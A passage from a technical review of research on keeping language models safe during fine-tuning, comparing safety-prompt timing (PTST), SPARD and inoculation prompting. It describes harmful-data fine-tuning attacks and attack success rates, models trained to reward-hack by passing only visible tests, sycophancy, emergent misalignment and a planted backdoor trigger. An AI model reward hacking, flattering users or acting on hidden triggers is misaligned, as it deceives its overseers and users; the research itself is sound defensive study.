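A second comparison found much worse results. In *SPARD*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K with extra maths problems added. They also fine-tuned the Qwen model on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions. They added harmful examples from one of four collections at a time, equal to 10% of the task's original training set. Two of the collections were BeaverTails and LatHarmful, the latter made up of instructions with harmful and harmless responses. The other two were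 rephrased versions of these, with BeaverTails questions turned into instructions and LatHarmful instructions turned into questions.

GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 5, and Chen and colleagues counted every score above 2 as a successful attack. Lyu and colleagues had counted only scores of 5, so these ASRs run higher. The table shows ASR and task accuracy as percentages, averaged over the four collections. "Safety examples" are randomly chosen refusals mixed in at 3% of the data.

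| Method | Qwen, GSM8K: ASR | Accuracy | Llama, GSM8K: ASR | Accuracy | Qwen, OpenBookQA: ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 19.02 | 77.71 | 30.60 | 62.32 | 19.02 | 77.60 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 87.93 | 86.77 | 91.36 | 72.27 | 40.29 | 83.70 |
| PTST | 74.64 | 85.06 | 79.48 | 73.75 | 30.30 | 83.25 |
| Safety examples | 73.59 | 86.28 | 82.01 | 72.21 | 41.69 | 84.15 |
| Lisa | 19.12 | 78.45 | 24.19 | 65.03 | 18.80 | 78.90 |
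| SafeGrad | 30.18 | 85.71 | 71.77 | 64.29 | 20.63 | 83.30 |
| SPARD | 9.45 | 85.77 | 12.09 | 71.23 | 14.54 | 83.25 |

PTST kept nearly all of the task accuracy and had the highest score of any method on the Llama model, but it did little for safety. After GSM8K training, both models still answered about three-quarters or more of the harmful requests, and PTST was the worst or second-worst of the five defences in all three experiments.

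PTST's effect also depended on the harmful data. On the Llama model, PTST lowered the ASR from 87.20% to 58.80% when the harmful examples and test requests came from BeaverTails. With LatHarmful, the ASR was 97.78% under PTST and 98.99% under plain fine-tuning, so the safety prompt had almost no effect. In the OpenBookQA experiment, PTST and plain fine-tuning have the same ASR (56.39%) and the same average score on the reworded BeaverTails data. This may be a coincidence or a copying error, so the PTST average is slightly less reliable.

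Lisa kept the Qwen model's ASR at its untuned level after GSM8K training, but it also kept maths accuracy from improving much. Accuracy was 77.71% before fine-tuning and 78.45% after.

### How SPARD works

SPARD treats safety as a limit that training may not exceed. After each ordinary step on the customer's data, it measures the model's error on a refusal taken from a safety set. If the error is within a tolerated value τ, it leaves the weights alone. If the error is higher, it moves them back towards the safe side:

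θ_new = θ⁺ − α g, with α = min((ℓ − τ) / ‖g‖², η)

In this formula, θ⁺ is the weights after the customer's step, ℓ is the error on the refusal, g is the gradient of that error, and η is a cap on the size of the correction. A small step of size α against the gradient lowers the error by about α‖g‖², so the first expression for α is just large enough to bring the error back to τ. Chen and colleagues call this a projection because it finds the nearest weights that satisfy an approximate version of the limit. Removing the cap lowered the Qwen model's average ASR on GSM8K from 9.45% to 5.03%, but it also lowered accuracy from 85.77% to 81.92%.

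Mixing refusals into the training data has the same aim as projection, but it pushes the model toward refusing equally hard whether or not the model has become less likely to refuse. With randomly chosen refusals, the Qwen model's average attack success rate (ASR) was 73.59% with mixing and 15.85% with projection. Part of the gap may come from repetition, since projection uses a refusal at every training step.

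The rest of SPARD is about which refusals to use. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on GSM8K with 10% BeaverTails data, using safety sets that ranged in similarity to the training data. The ASR was 68.8% with the least similar refusals, 11.4% at moderate to high similarity, and 16.6% with the most similar, which averaged about 0.94 on a scale where 1 means identical direction. They attribute the rise at the highest similarity to redundancy, since refusals that resemble the same few training examples also resemble one another and don't cover other kinds of harm.

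They therefore score a whole set of refusals at once. The probability of choosing a set C is proportional to

∏ qᵢ^(2β) · det(L_C)

where qᵢ is the similarity of refusal i to its closest training example and β sets how much similarity counts. The determinant det(L_C) measures how widely the refusals in the set differ from one another, and it shrinks towards zero when two are nearly alike. Choosing refusals this way brought the average ASR down from 15.85%, with random choice, to 9.45%. Choosing only the most similar ones gave 16.51%, slightly worse than choosing at random.

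SPARD gives weaker support than it seems to for the idea that safety examples should resemble the task, which would agree with the results of Eiras and colleagues. The training data against which Chen and colleagues measured similarity already included the harmful examples, so a refusal could score highly because it answered a request like the attacker's, even if it did not resemble a maths problem. In their plot, the most similar refusals clustered around the attack data. The candidate refusals also came from the same four collections as the harmful examples and the test requests. A provider whose safety data look nothing like the customer's harmful examples should expect less protection.

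### Why the two comparisons disagree

The next table compares PTST's results. The rows with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ come from Yi and colleagues and are averaged over training sets with 5% to 25% harmful examples. The other rows come from Chen and colleagues and use 10% harmful examples. The last column is the reduction in ASR as a proportion of the ASR after plain fine-tuning.

| Model | Task | Learning rate | ASR, plain fine-tuning | ASR, PTST | Fall |
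|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | SST2 | 10⁻⁵ | 49.36% | 11.70% | 76% |
| Gemma 3 4B | News topics | 10⁻⁵ | 42.00% | 14.58% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 4B | GSM8K | 10⁻⁵ | 33.22% | 6.84% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B | SST2 | 10⁻⁵ | 53.06% | 16.26% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SST2 | 10⁻⁵ | 45.52% | 9.82% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 5×10⁻⁵ | 87.93% | 74.64% | 15% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GSM8K | 5×10⁻⁵ | 91.36% | 79.48% | 13% |
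| Qwen2.5 7B | OpenBookQA | 5×10⁻⁵ | 40.29% | 30.30% | 25% |

The amount of training is a more likely reason for the difference than the starting model or the judge. Qwen2.5 7B appears in both papers, so the starting model can't be the main reason. The judges differ, but a stricter judge alone would hardly turn a 78% fall into a 15% one. Chen and colleagues used a learning rate five times higher and, for GSM8K, a larger dataset. Their plain fine-tuning run for Qwen did far more damage than any run by Yi and colleagues. In the OpenBookQA runs, which lasted three epochs instead of ten, PTST removed a larger share of the harmful answers, though the change of task may account for some of that.

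I think a safety prompt added at deployment can restrain a model that was lightly trained to comply with harmful requests, but not one that was thoroughly trained to. This is a guess, because no experiment has measured PTST while varying only the amount of harmful training.

Like the study by Xiao and colleagues, both comparisons lack a model trained and served with the safety prompt, so they can't show whether leaving the prompt out of training still helps when the data are harmful.

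Newer work doesn't fill the gap. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) compares seven defences and its own method on Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen 3.5 models, but leaves out PTST. On SST2 with the smaller Qwen model, increasing the harmful share from 5% to 50% raised ASR from 37.7% to 44.5% for SafeGrad and from 39.5% to 48.9% for Lisa. With the two safest existing defences on GSM8K, the model barely learned the task, scoring about 14% against 63% for plain fine-tuning. Lisa had the same problem in the SPARD experiments, which is a good reason to read any low ASR alongside the task score.

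### The objection to templates, and combining PTST with other defences

Chen and colleagues object that PTST relies on "carefully crafted prompt templates", which limits where developers can apply it. The objection is partly fair, because accuracy in the original experiments depended heavily on the training template, and a team has to keep two templates in sync for as long as the model is in service. But the safety prompt seems to need less care than Chen and colleagues imply. When fine-tuning on harmless data, Lyu and colleagues got good results with both Meta's safety prompt and shorter ones. I have found no comparison of different wordings for harmful data.

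PTST's defenders can reply that it adds almost no training time. Chen and colleagues report that fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K took 253 minutes with or without PTST. Mixing in safety examples added 2.9% to that time, SPARD 8.1%, Lisa 9.8% and SafeGrad 54.2%. PTST sometimes lowers accuracy a little. The largest loss in either comparison was on the news task, where accuracy averaged 83.07% with PTST and 86.73% without it.

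PTST should also be easy to combine with the other methods, since they change the training and PTST changes the prompt. Li and colleagues found that defences acting at one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks made at another, which is another reason to use more than one. But the combination is nearly untested on harmful data. Yi and colleagues and Chen and colleagues only compare PTST with their own methods, SafeGrad and SPARD, and neither group reports results for those methods with a safety prompt added when the model is deployed. Lyu and colleagues did combine PTST with safety examples, but only when fine-tuning on harmless maths data.

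The closest result on harmful data is Wang and colleagues' run with Meta's safety prompt as the prefix, but it doesn't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the refusals. A provider could measure the benefit of combining methods at little expense by testing a model trained with SafeGrad or SPARD twice, once with the safety prompt at inference and once without.

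## Why changing the template preserves refusals

Training with a safety prompt can leave a model less safe under that prompt than training without the prompt. Adding the prompt can even increase harmful answers. After maths training with Meta's safety prompt, Llama 2-Chat had an attack success rate on DirectHarm4 of 6.83% with the bare chat template and 18.08% with the safety prompt.

Lyu and colleagues call their understanding of PTST "quite limited". They suggest that it relies on compositional generalisation, the ability to combine separately learned skills in ways that never appeared in training. Llama 2-Chat learned maths in one template, and it learned to follow safety instructions during its original training. When deployed, it has to do both at once, and it mostly can. This suggestion identifies an ability the model needs for PTST to work, but it doesn't explain how the model does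 it or why including the safety prompt during fine-tuning does so much damage.

### Two candidate explanations

According to the format explanation, the model may learn to answer whatever follows the training template, because every training example opens with that template and ends with an answer, never a refusal. It may therefore keep its old refusals after other openings. Lyu and colleagues reasoned similarly when they designed their study. They thought that if harmless data teach a model to follow harmful instructions, the template used in training is the most likely to trigger that behavior. The format explanation predicts that, for any test template, a model trained with that template will be less safe than a model trained with another.

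The pressure explanation relies on the fact that training makes larger corrections for less expected tokens. If the model gives the right token a probability p, the gradient of the error with respect to that token's score is p − 1, which is close to zero when the model already expects the token and close to −1 when it doesn't. Meta's safety prompt lowers the untuned Llama 2-Chat's maths accuracy by about two-thirds, so training with the prompt may require larger corrections to get the same answers. If some of those corrections make the model more likely to answer requests in general, it will also answer more harmful ones, whatever the template. If this explanation is right, training with the safety prompt should leave a model less safe under every test template, and the effect should be largest where the prompt suppressed the most answers.

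Both explanations predict the main PTST result, that a model served with the safety prompt is safer if it was trained without that prompt. Their predictions differ when the owner serves the model with chat:vanilla, which omits the prompt. In that case, the format explanation predicts that a model trained with chat:llama will be safer than one trained with chat:vanilla, and the pressure explanation predicts the reverse.

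### What the published figures show

Lyu and colleagues published the figures needed for this comparison but did not use them to test the two explanations, so the interpretation below is not theirs. The table gives the ASR on DirectHarm4, in per cent, for models tested with chat:vanilla. The last column shows how many points the safety prompt lowered each model's accuracy before fine-tuning, measured on ARC-Easy for OpenOrca and on GSM8K for the rest.

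| Model and training data | Untuned | Trained with chat:vanilla | Trained with chat:llama | Accuracy lost to the safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat, GSM8K | 2.75 | 11.00 | 6.83 | 13.80 |
| Llama 2-Chat, OpenOrca | 2.75 | 36.25 | 18.50 | 22.03 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 27.25 | 22.75 | 36.25 | 1.66 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 50.00 | 77.25 | 74.00 | 5.46 |

Neither explanation fits all three models. The format explanation fits Llama 2-Chat on both datasets. The pressure explanation fits GPT-3.5, since training with the safety prompt left it less safe even when the prompt was absent. On Mistral, the results for the two training templates differ by only 13 requests out of 400, and both templates seriously damaged the model's safety.

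The pressure explanation also mispredicts the size of the damage. It predicts the most damage on Llama 2-Chat, where the safety prompt suppressed the most correct answers, but the result there was in the opposite direction. The only model that fits is GPT-3.5, which lost the least accuracy to the prompt. This is weaker evidence against the explanation than it seems, because accuracy is an indirect measure, and a maths score can fall because the model reasons badly as well as because it refuses. A fair test would use the probability that the untuned model gave to the training answers.

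Chance could explain part of the disagreement. The GPT-3.5, Mistral and OpenOrca figures come from single runs, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found surprisingly large swings in safety results after seemingly unimportant changes to the fine-tuning set-up. The GPT-3.5 gap of 13.5 points is more than three times the largest standard deviation among the chat-template pairs on Llama 2-Chat, so it is probably real, though nobody has measured how much GPT-3.5 varies between runs.

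For Llama 2-Chat, the results with other test templates are mixed. If the owner tests with chat:alpaca, the template is new to models trained with either chat:vanilla or chat:llama, so the format explanation predicts little difference between them. That holds for Llama 2-Chat after GSM8K (20.50% and 18.92%) and for Mistral (79.50% and 80.00%). GPT-3.5 again fits the pressure explanation, at 6.75% after training with chat:vanilla and 16.75% after training with chat:llama. But under text:alpaca, Llama 2-Chat reached 63.00% after training with the safety prompt and 33.50% after training with chat:vanilla, so the damage from training with the safety prompt spread to a very different format.

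Fine-tuning with two other safety prompts also caused damage under chat:vanilla. Llama 2-Chat models fine-tuned with Self-Reminder and In-context Defense had ASRs of 12.42% and 19.17% respectively under chat:vanilla, compared with 11.00% for the model fine-tuned with chat:vanilla. The Self-Reminder gap is well within the variation between seeds, but the In-context Defense gap is not. In-context Defense ends with a user turn identical to chat:vanilla, so the format explanation can account for some of the damage. It can't explain why the model had a higher ASR than the one fine-tuned with chat:vanilla.

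### What happens to the safety prompt itself

The three models do show one common pattern in the next table, which gives the change in ASR when the owner serves the same model with Meta's safety prompt instead of the bare chat template.

| Model (GSM8K) | Untuned | Trained with chat:vanilla | Trained with chat:llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat | 2.75 → 0.00 | 11.00 → 1.08 | 6.83 → 18.08 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.25 → 0.75 | 22.75 → 4.50 | 36.25 → 27.00 |
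| Mistral 7B | 50.00 → 4.50 | 77.25 → 19.00 | 74.00 → 48.00 |

After training without the safety prompt, adding it removed 90% of the harmful answers on Llama 2-Chat, 80% on GPT-3.5 and 75% on Mistral. After training with the prompt, adding it removed only 26% on GPT-3.5 and 35% on Mistral, and it increased harmful answers on Llama 2-Chat. Training with a safety prompt greatly weakens the prompt's effect, which PTST avoids by adding the prompt only after training.

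So part of the safety loss is specific to the prompt used in fine-tuning, which fits the format explanation. But a new format alone gives no protection, as the chat:alpaca results showed. PTST seems to need both an instruction the model learned to follow before fine-tuning and fine-tuning data that doesn't train the model to ignore it.

### Evidence that behaviour attaches to prompts

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how far a newly trained behaviour spreads beyond its training prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B on four behaviours, including mentioning goblins and writing code that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones. They used 15 system prompts, training a separate model for each combination of base model, behaviour and prompt (120 in all), and tested each model with all 15. They scored narrowness as the rate of the behaviour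 under the training prompt minus its average rate under the others.

Some behaviours stayed confined to their training prompt, while others, such as those trained with "You are a helpful assistant", spread widely. To predict which would spread, Zhao and colleagues compared each system prompt with the model's default, the template with no system message added. For each prompt, they averaged the model's internal state at the last input token over 10,000 web texts and measured how far this average was from the default's. Prompts further from the default before fine-tuning tended to produce narrower behaviours, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3 and 0.59 for Llama 3.1.

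This is good evidence that training can tie a behaviour to a prompt, but it complicates the format explanation of PTST. PTST usually trains with no system prompt or a plain one, close to the default, so the readiness to answer should spread widely, including to the safety prompt. A small test by Zhao and colleagues suggests why the model can still be safe. They trained Qwen3 4B to accept harmful requests with no system prompt, and it then accepted all of them. With a system prompt that told it to refuse, it accepted 26.2%, compared with zero for the untuned model. The habit had spread to the new prompt, but the instruction suppressed most of it. Training on harmful requests is much harsher than training on maths, so an ordinary PTST run should leave less harmful compliance.

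Zhao and colleagues also tested which tokens the behaviour depends on by replacing the fine-tuned model's internal activity at chosen tokens with the untuned model's and measuring how much of the behaviour disappeared. Narrow behaviours depended more on the system prompt's tokens, and broad ones more on the tokens that open the assistant's reply, which are the same in every chat template.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that those reply-opening tokens also carry signals of refusal when a request is harmful. Fine-tuning that changes what happens at these tokens could therefore weaken refusals under every chat template, while changes at the safety prompt's own tokens would matter only when the prompt is present. Neither study tested this on a model that lost refusals through harmless training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) makes a compatible argument, that harmless fine-tuning disrupts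 the mechanism that routes a request to a refusal. If so, refusals are easily lost but recoverable, which would help explain how a prompt can restore them.

### Evidence that pressure can spread

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest support for the pressure explanation in *Safety Offset Learning*. They trained chat models on harmless answers to harmless requests that the untuned models tended to refuse. The models then became more willing to answer harmful requests as well.

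One experiment isolated the effect of how many refusals the training has to overcome. Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on four small training sets with the same answers but differently worded requests, of which the untuned model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% respectively. The average harmfulness of the model's answers on AdvBench, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1.01 before training and 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 respectively after it. Harmfulness increased with the initial refusal rate, though each figure comes from a single run.

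Training the model to comply with requests it had refused did not always weaken its other refusals. The untuned model refused more than 90% of the requests in each of two other training sets, but its ASR on AdvBench after fine-tuning was 5% with one set and 69% with the other. In the first set, a cue at a predictable place in every request caused the refusals. Wang, Hu and colleagues infer that the model learned to discount this cue and kept its other refusals. Without a predictable cue, the model could fit the data only by becoming less inclined to refuse in general. These were also single runs, but chance is unlikely to explain a 64-point gap.

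A safety prompt is a very predictable cue because the same words appear in the same place in every example. This evidence suggests that training with it would mainly teach the model to discount the prompt, with little effect elsewhere. The results for Llama 2-Chat and Mistral under chat:vanilla fit this, as does the prompt's loss of effect on all three models. The results for GPT-3.5 don't fit, and neither do those for Llama 2-Chat trained with In-context Defense, which also puts the same text before every message.

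The meaning of the training prompt can matter as well as its position. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit factual errors and then tested whether they would also admit to hidden objectives. Training with a system prompt that told the model to admit errors made this honesty spread less, while training with one that gave the model a broadly honest character made it spread more. An explanation that treats the safety prompt only as a format, or only as an obstacle to answering, may therefore be incomplete.

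### Context confusion

Bakman and colleagues studied a related failure of harmless training, which they call context confusion. A model learns a behaviour that is appropriate in one setting, then applies it in a similar setting where it is inappropriate. In one of their three experiments, on privacy, a model that learned to advise keeping research data also advised keeping app users' data.

In a second experiment, they trained the models on questions about animal breeding, where choosing by sex is normal, and tested them on fairness between men and women. The share of answers that a judge model rated as misaligned rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1% across four models. In the third, they trained on accurate accounts of dangerous acts, such as animals leaping from cliffs or boxers fighting, and tested on questions about people's safety. Misaligned answers rose from 6.3–6.9% to 17.0–18.3% on the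 two Qwen3 models, and by at most 6.3 percentage points on the two Llama models, which had started much higher.

The damage was mostly confined to the setting that resembled the training data. Models trained on one subject changed little on the other two or on general alignment tests, with a few exceptions among the Llama models. Rewording the test questions to share fewer words with the training questions reduced the misalignment but did not remove it.

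Context confusion also occurred with existing data. Bakman and colleagues picked 391 examples from Dolly that ask the model to choose between options, for example which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Models trained on these were more likely to give unfair answers to similarly phrased questions about groups of people than models trained on 391 random Dolly examples.

To explain the spread, Bakman and colleagues took the model's internal state at the last token of each question, at every layer, and computed the cosine similarity between training and test questions. In the untuned model, test questions were almost as similar to the training questions as the training questions were to one another, and much more similar than ordinary Dolly questions were. Fine-tuning shifted the internal states for training and test questions in similar directions. When the researchers added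 the average shift for training questions to the untuned model's internal states for test questions, the model gave misaligned answers far more often than when they added a shift in a random direction.

They then reduced the similarity by subtracting a multiple of the test questions' average internal state from the state of every training question, at every layer, during fine-tuning. This substantially lowered misalignment in most of the settings they tried, but the model also learned the training data less well. The error on the training answers fell from 3.99 to 1.32 with the intervention and to 0.94 without it, so weaker learning may account for some of the drop in misalignment.

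These results are only indirect evidence about safety prompts. Bakman and colleagues varied the subject of the questions and kept the template fixed, and they measured bad advice instead of lost refusals. They also distinguish their work from research on lost refusals, which they say attributes the loss to forgetting. Still, PTST could work through a similar mechanism. A safety prompt may move the model's internal state for a harmful request away from its state for the training examples, so that the request triggers less of what the model learned from them. This would also explain why Xiao and colleagues found that requests phrased like the training data often got past the safety prompt, since that phrasing would move the state back toward the training examples.

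Similarity can't be the full explanation, because chat:alpaca was also unfamiliar and gave no protection. Results from Bakman and colleagues also suggest this. They began each test question with a general instruction to distinguish carefully between contexts. The instruction lowered misalignment on privacy by up to six points and sometimes raised it on the other subjects. Examples of good answers on the test subject removed nearly all the misalignment in most cases. A new instruction may do little unless the model has already learned to act on it, as chat models have with safety instructions.

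### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The published grids don't show which explanation is right, because Meta's safety prompt is longer than the bare template, mentions safety, and makes the untuned model worse at maths. An experiment could vary these differences separately by training models on the same maths problems with four kinds of system prompt and testing them all with chat:vanilla. The table gives the expected ASR relative to the model trained without a system prompt.

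| System prompt in training | Format explanation | Pressure explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | Baseline |
| Neutral text as long as Meta's prompt | Lower | About the same |
| Meta's safety prompt | Lower | Higher |
| A safety prompt reworded in every example | Lower, but by less | Higher |

The neutral text acts as a placebo. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* describes a similar control for inoculation prompting, which means training a model with a prompt that asks for an unwanted trait, then serving the model without that prompt. Inoculation prompts reduced the spread of bad behaviour more than placebo prompts did, so their content mattered. The reworded prompt removes the fixed text that the model could learn to associate with a habit. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) found that even arbitrary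 fixed prompts can keep a learned trait from appearing when the prompts are absent, and they tested rewording as a way to prevent this.

The experimenter should also measure the pressure directly. Before training, they could record the probability that the untuned model gives to the training answers under each prompt, and count how many of the maths problems it refuses. If the attack success rate after training rises with the initial error on those answers, and the neutral prompt does no extra damage, this would support the pressure explanation in a way that accuracy figures can't.

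Each model should also be tested with chat:llama and with one template that none of the runs used, to show whether damage spreads to unfamiliar formats. With three seeds, each starting model requires 12 fine-tuned models and 36 safety tests. Grading those tests with GPT-4 would cost at least $180 at the price Lyu and colleagues reported, which was more than five dollars a test, and training would add to that. The experiment would need at least two starting models, because the existing figures for Llama 2-Chat and GPT-3.5 conflict.

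## Unwanted behaviour that stays tied to the training prompt

PTST leaves a prompt out of training and adds it in service. An owner can also do the reverse and train with a prompt that is left out in service. This helps when the training answers contain a trait the owner doesn't want. If the training prompt asks for that trait, much of the trait stays tied to the prompt, so the served model shows less of it.

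Two groups published this method in October 2025, in separate papers both titled *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff et al., 2025; Wichers, Ebtekar et al., 2025). They had found that they were testing the same idea and settled on one name for it.

### How inoculation prompting works

Suppose an owner wants to teach a model Python from a set of worked solutions, but many of the solutions cheat. Each cheating solution simply returns the value expected by the test shown in the question, so it passes that test and fails on any other input. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a check without doing the task. The owner follows these steps.

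1. Write an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, here code that passes only the test shown.
2. Check that the untuned model shows the trait when it gets the instruction.
3. Add the instruction to every training example, leave the answers as they are, and fine-tune as usual.
4. In service, leave the instruction out.

When the training prompt asks for cheating, a cheating solution is the right reply, so training needs to change the model's general habits less than it would if the prompt were an ordinary request. The table compares the method with PTST.

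| Method | Prompt in training | Prompt in service | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTST | No safety prompt | Safety prompt added | Refusals weakened as a side effect of training |
| Inoculation prompting | Request for the unwanted trait added | Request removed | A trait that the training answers display |

Wichers and colleagues sometimes added an instruction against the trait in step 4, which combines the two methods.

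### Separating one trait from another

In a first toy experiment, Tan and colleagues rewrote the answers to GSM8K maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters, and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on them. The model also used Spanish and capitals when it answered 100 general chat prompts. When every training example carried the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered the chat prompts in English but still often used capitals. When the training prompt was about capitals instead, it answered in lower-case Spanish. However, the Spanish prompt also made GPT-4.1 learn capitals less well, which didn't happen with Qwen2.5 7B.

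In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without inoculation, the model used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When only the Spanish answers had the prompt about Spanish, the model reliably answered in French.

Tan and colleagues then studied emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad data. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after training models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which was in the training data. Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment by sampling 100 answers to each of eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, and scoring them with a judge model.

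Tan and colleagues used three datasets that produce emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking, and a harmless-looking set in which the assistant has odd tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the broad misbehaviour on all three. Without the prompt, the models still showed the narrow habit each dataset taught, such as writing insecure code. A developer who wants secure code would need a training prompt that targets insecure code specifically.

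One prompt that described a model whose code often has a subtle error was protective, but a near-copy that didn't mention errors was not. Tan and colleagues also planted a trigger string in the requests for 6,000 insecure code samples and mixed these with 6,000 secure ones, so that the model misbehaved only when the string appeared. They largely disabled the trigger by training with a prompt that described a model as evil only when an unusual token appears. Writing that prompt didn't require knowing the trigger or which examples contained it.

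### A direct comparison with PTST

Wichers and colleagues used PTST as a baseline, so their paper comes closest to a direct comparison of the two methods. For that baseline, they trained on ordinary prompts and added an instruction against the unwanted trait at test time. The table lists their four settings.

| Model | Skill to learn | Unwanted trait | Inoculation against PTST |
|---|---|---|---|
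| Qwen 2 7B, base | Python coding | Code that passes only the visible test | All four prompts did better than PTST |
| Llama 3 8B | Rating restaurant reviews from 0 to 4 | Higher ratings whenever a review mentions ambience | The worst prompt did substantially better |
| Gemma 2B | Greatest common divisors | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | Most prompts asserting that the user was right helped; the best of seven PTST prompts helped a little |
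| Qwen 2 7B, base | Persuasive replies to Reddit posts | Insults and harassment | Four of five prompts did better |

In the coding experiment, every training solution cheated, yet with two of the four inoculation prompts the fine-tuned model wrote more correct solutions than the untuned one. A correct solution had to pass the visible test and two hidden ones. The model probably learned from the cheating examples to follow instructions and write valid code, but not to cheat by default.

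These results provide little evidence about PTST's main use. In all four settings the unwanted trait is in the training answers, while Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned on correct maths and on medical conversations. PTST also relies on a chat model's earlier training to follow safety instructions, which Qwen 2 base did not have. PTST's weak results here are consistent with the other evidence that a prompt added at serving does less when the model is trained directly on the bad behaviour.

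Inoculation has drawbacks too. The model's owner has to know what the unwanted trait is, and small changes of wording can matter a great deal. In the divisor task, telling Gemma to "behave" as if the user's solution were correct worked far better than telling it to "respond" that way. Inoculation made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested more likely to show the trait when a user asked for it. One of these, Qwen 2.5 7B base, also became more willing to follow other harmful requests. Applying the method to data without the bad trait caused no significant loss on the tasks, although a model trained on polite Reddit replies followed general instructions less well.

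### A formula for how much of a trait carries over

Wichers and colleagues sketch the mechanism using T(M, C), the level of a trait that a model M shows under a prompt C. M₀ is the untuned model, C₀ is the ordinary prompt, and Cₛ is the prompt with the inoculation instruction s. Mₛ is the model after training with Cₛ, and T* is the level of the trait in the training answers.

They assume that training continues until the model matches the training answers under its training prompt, so T(Mₛ, Cₛ) = T*. Training has therefore changed the trait by T* − T(M₀, Cₛ) under that prompt. If a share k of the change carries over to the ordinary prompt, then

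T(Mₛ, C₀) = T(M₀, C₀) + k (T* − T(M₀, Cₛ))

For example, a trait such as flattery could be scored from 0 to 100. The untuned model scores 10 with the ordinary prompt, the training answers score 80, and k is 1, so the whole change carries over.

| Training prompt | Untuned model's score under that prompt | Change from training | Score in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | +70 | 80 |
| Mild request for flattery | 30 | +50 | 60 |
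| Strong request for flattery | 75 | +5 | 15 |
| Request for more flattery than the data contain | 85 | −5 | 5 |
| Instruction not to flatter | 0 | +80 | 90 |

The more strongly a prompt requests the trait, the less training has to add. An instruction against the trait has the worst result, because training must first overcome it. This formula expresses the pressure explanation of PTST if the trait is willingness to answer and the safety prompt is the instruction against it. Wichers and colleagues don't apply their formula to safety prompts, and the published figures only partly support doing so, since GPT-3.5 behaved as the last row predicts but Llama 2-Chat did not.

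The formula also covers skills the owner wants to keep. Suppose the untuned model scores 20 on such a skill and the training answers score 90. If the inoculation prompt leaves the score at 20, the model learns the full 70 points. If the prompt raises the score to 70, the model gains only 20 points and reaches 40 in service. Wichers and colleagues saw this with GPT-4.1 mini. When the answers were playful and brief, a training prompt that asked for brevity removed the brevity and kept almost all the playfulness. When the answers were empathetic and playful, a prompt that asked for playfulness also blocked the empathy, since playful replies tend to be empathetic already. Across 32 combinations of traits and prompts, k was close to 1 and fell a little when the effects were large.

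An owner can measure T(M₀, Cₛ), how much of the trait a prompt draws out before training, for many candidate prompts. In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues checked, prompts that drew out more of the trait before training also protected better against it, with correlations of 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90.

The fifth case, Qwen 2 base on code, is hard for the theory to explain. None of the prompts made the untuned model cheat, so if k were 1 they should have given no protection, but they did. A smaller k, meaning that the cheating stayed partly tied to the training prompt, would explain the result. But unrelated instructions, such as a ban on the C# language, protected much less, so k would have to depend on what the prompt means.

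### What the prompt changes during training

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on "evil" answers. They placed a request for such answers before the user's first message in each example, choosing it at random from a set of three.

The requests made the training answers more predictable for the model, lowering its average error per token from 3.703 to 3.358. Neutral prompts raised it to 3.831. This fits the idea that inoculation works by reducing how much training pushes the model to change.

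They then compared the direction in which training pushes the model's internal state, at one layer, with a direction that represents the evil character. The cosine similarity was 0.0122 without any defence and 0.0023 with the inoculation prompts, so the push towards evil had nearly gone.

That change is not what protects the model. When Grant and colleagues deleted this component of the training signal in an inoculated run, the model's evil score was 1.1 out of 100, compared with 1.2 when they left it in. Deleting it in an undefended run lowered the score only from 90.0 to 89.6, but forcing it to point away from evil lowered the score to 0.5. The component's direction can clearly affect what a model learns, but inoculation must also act through other parts of the signal, and Grant and colleagues do not fully explain how.

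Grant and colleagues also tested whether any fixed text could replace the request. Models trained with random sentences kept 97% of the evil score of an undefended model, and those trained with neutral instructions kept 95%. Riché and Warncke had found that arbitrary prompts can confine a trait to the training prompt, and Grant and colleagues found a weaker sign of the same effect. When they changed the system prompt between training and testing, most of the evil that remained after inoculation disappeared.

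Repeating a single prompt mattered more. On data that teach sycophancy, the undefended model scored 94.1, a model trained with a bank of three requests scored 41.1, and models trained with a single fixed request averaged 5.6. Lower error alone doesn't obviously explain this gap. A model can more easily learn to associate a habit with one fixed text than with several, so the strongest protection would also depend most on the prompt.

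### Bad behaviour behind a cue

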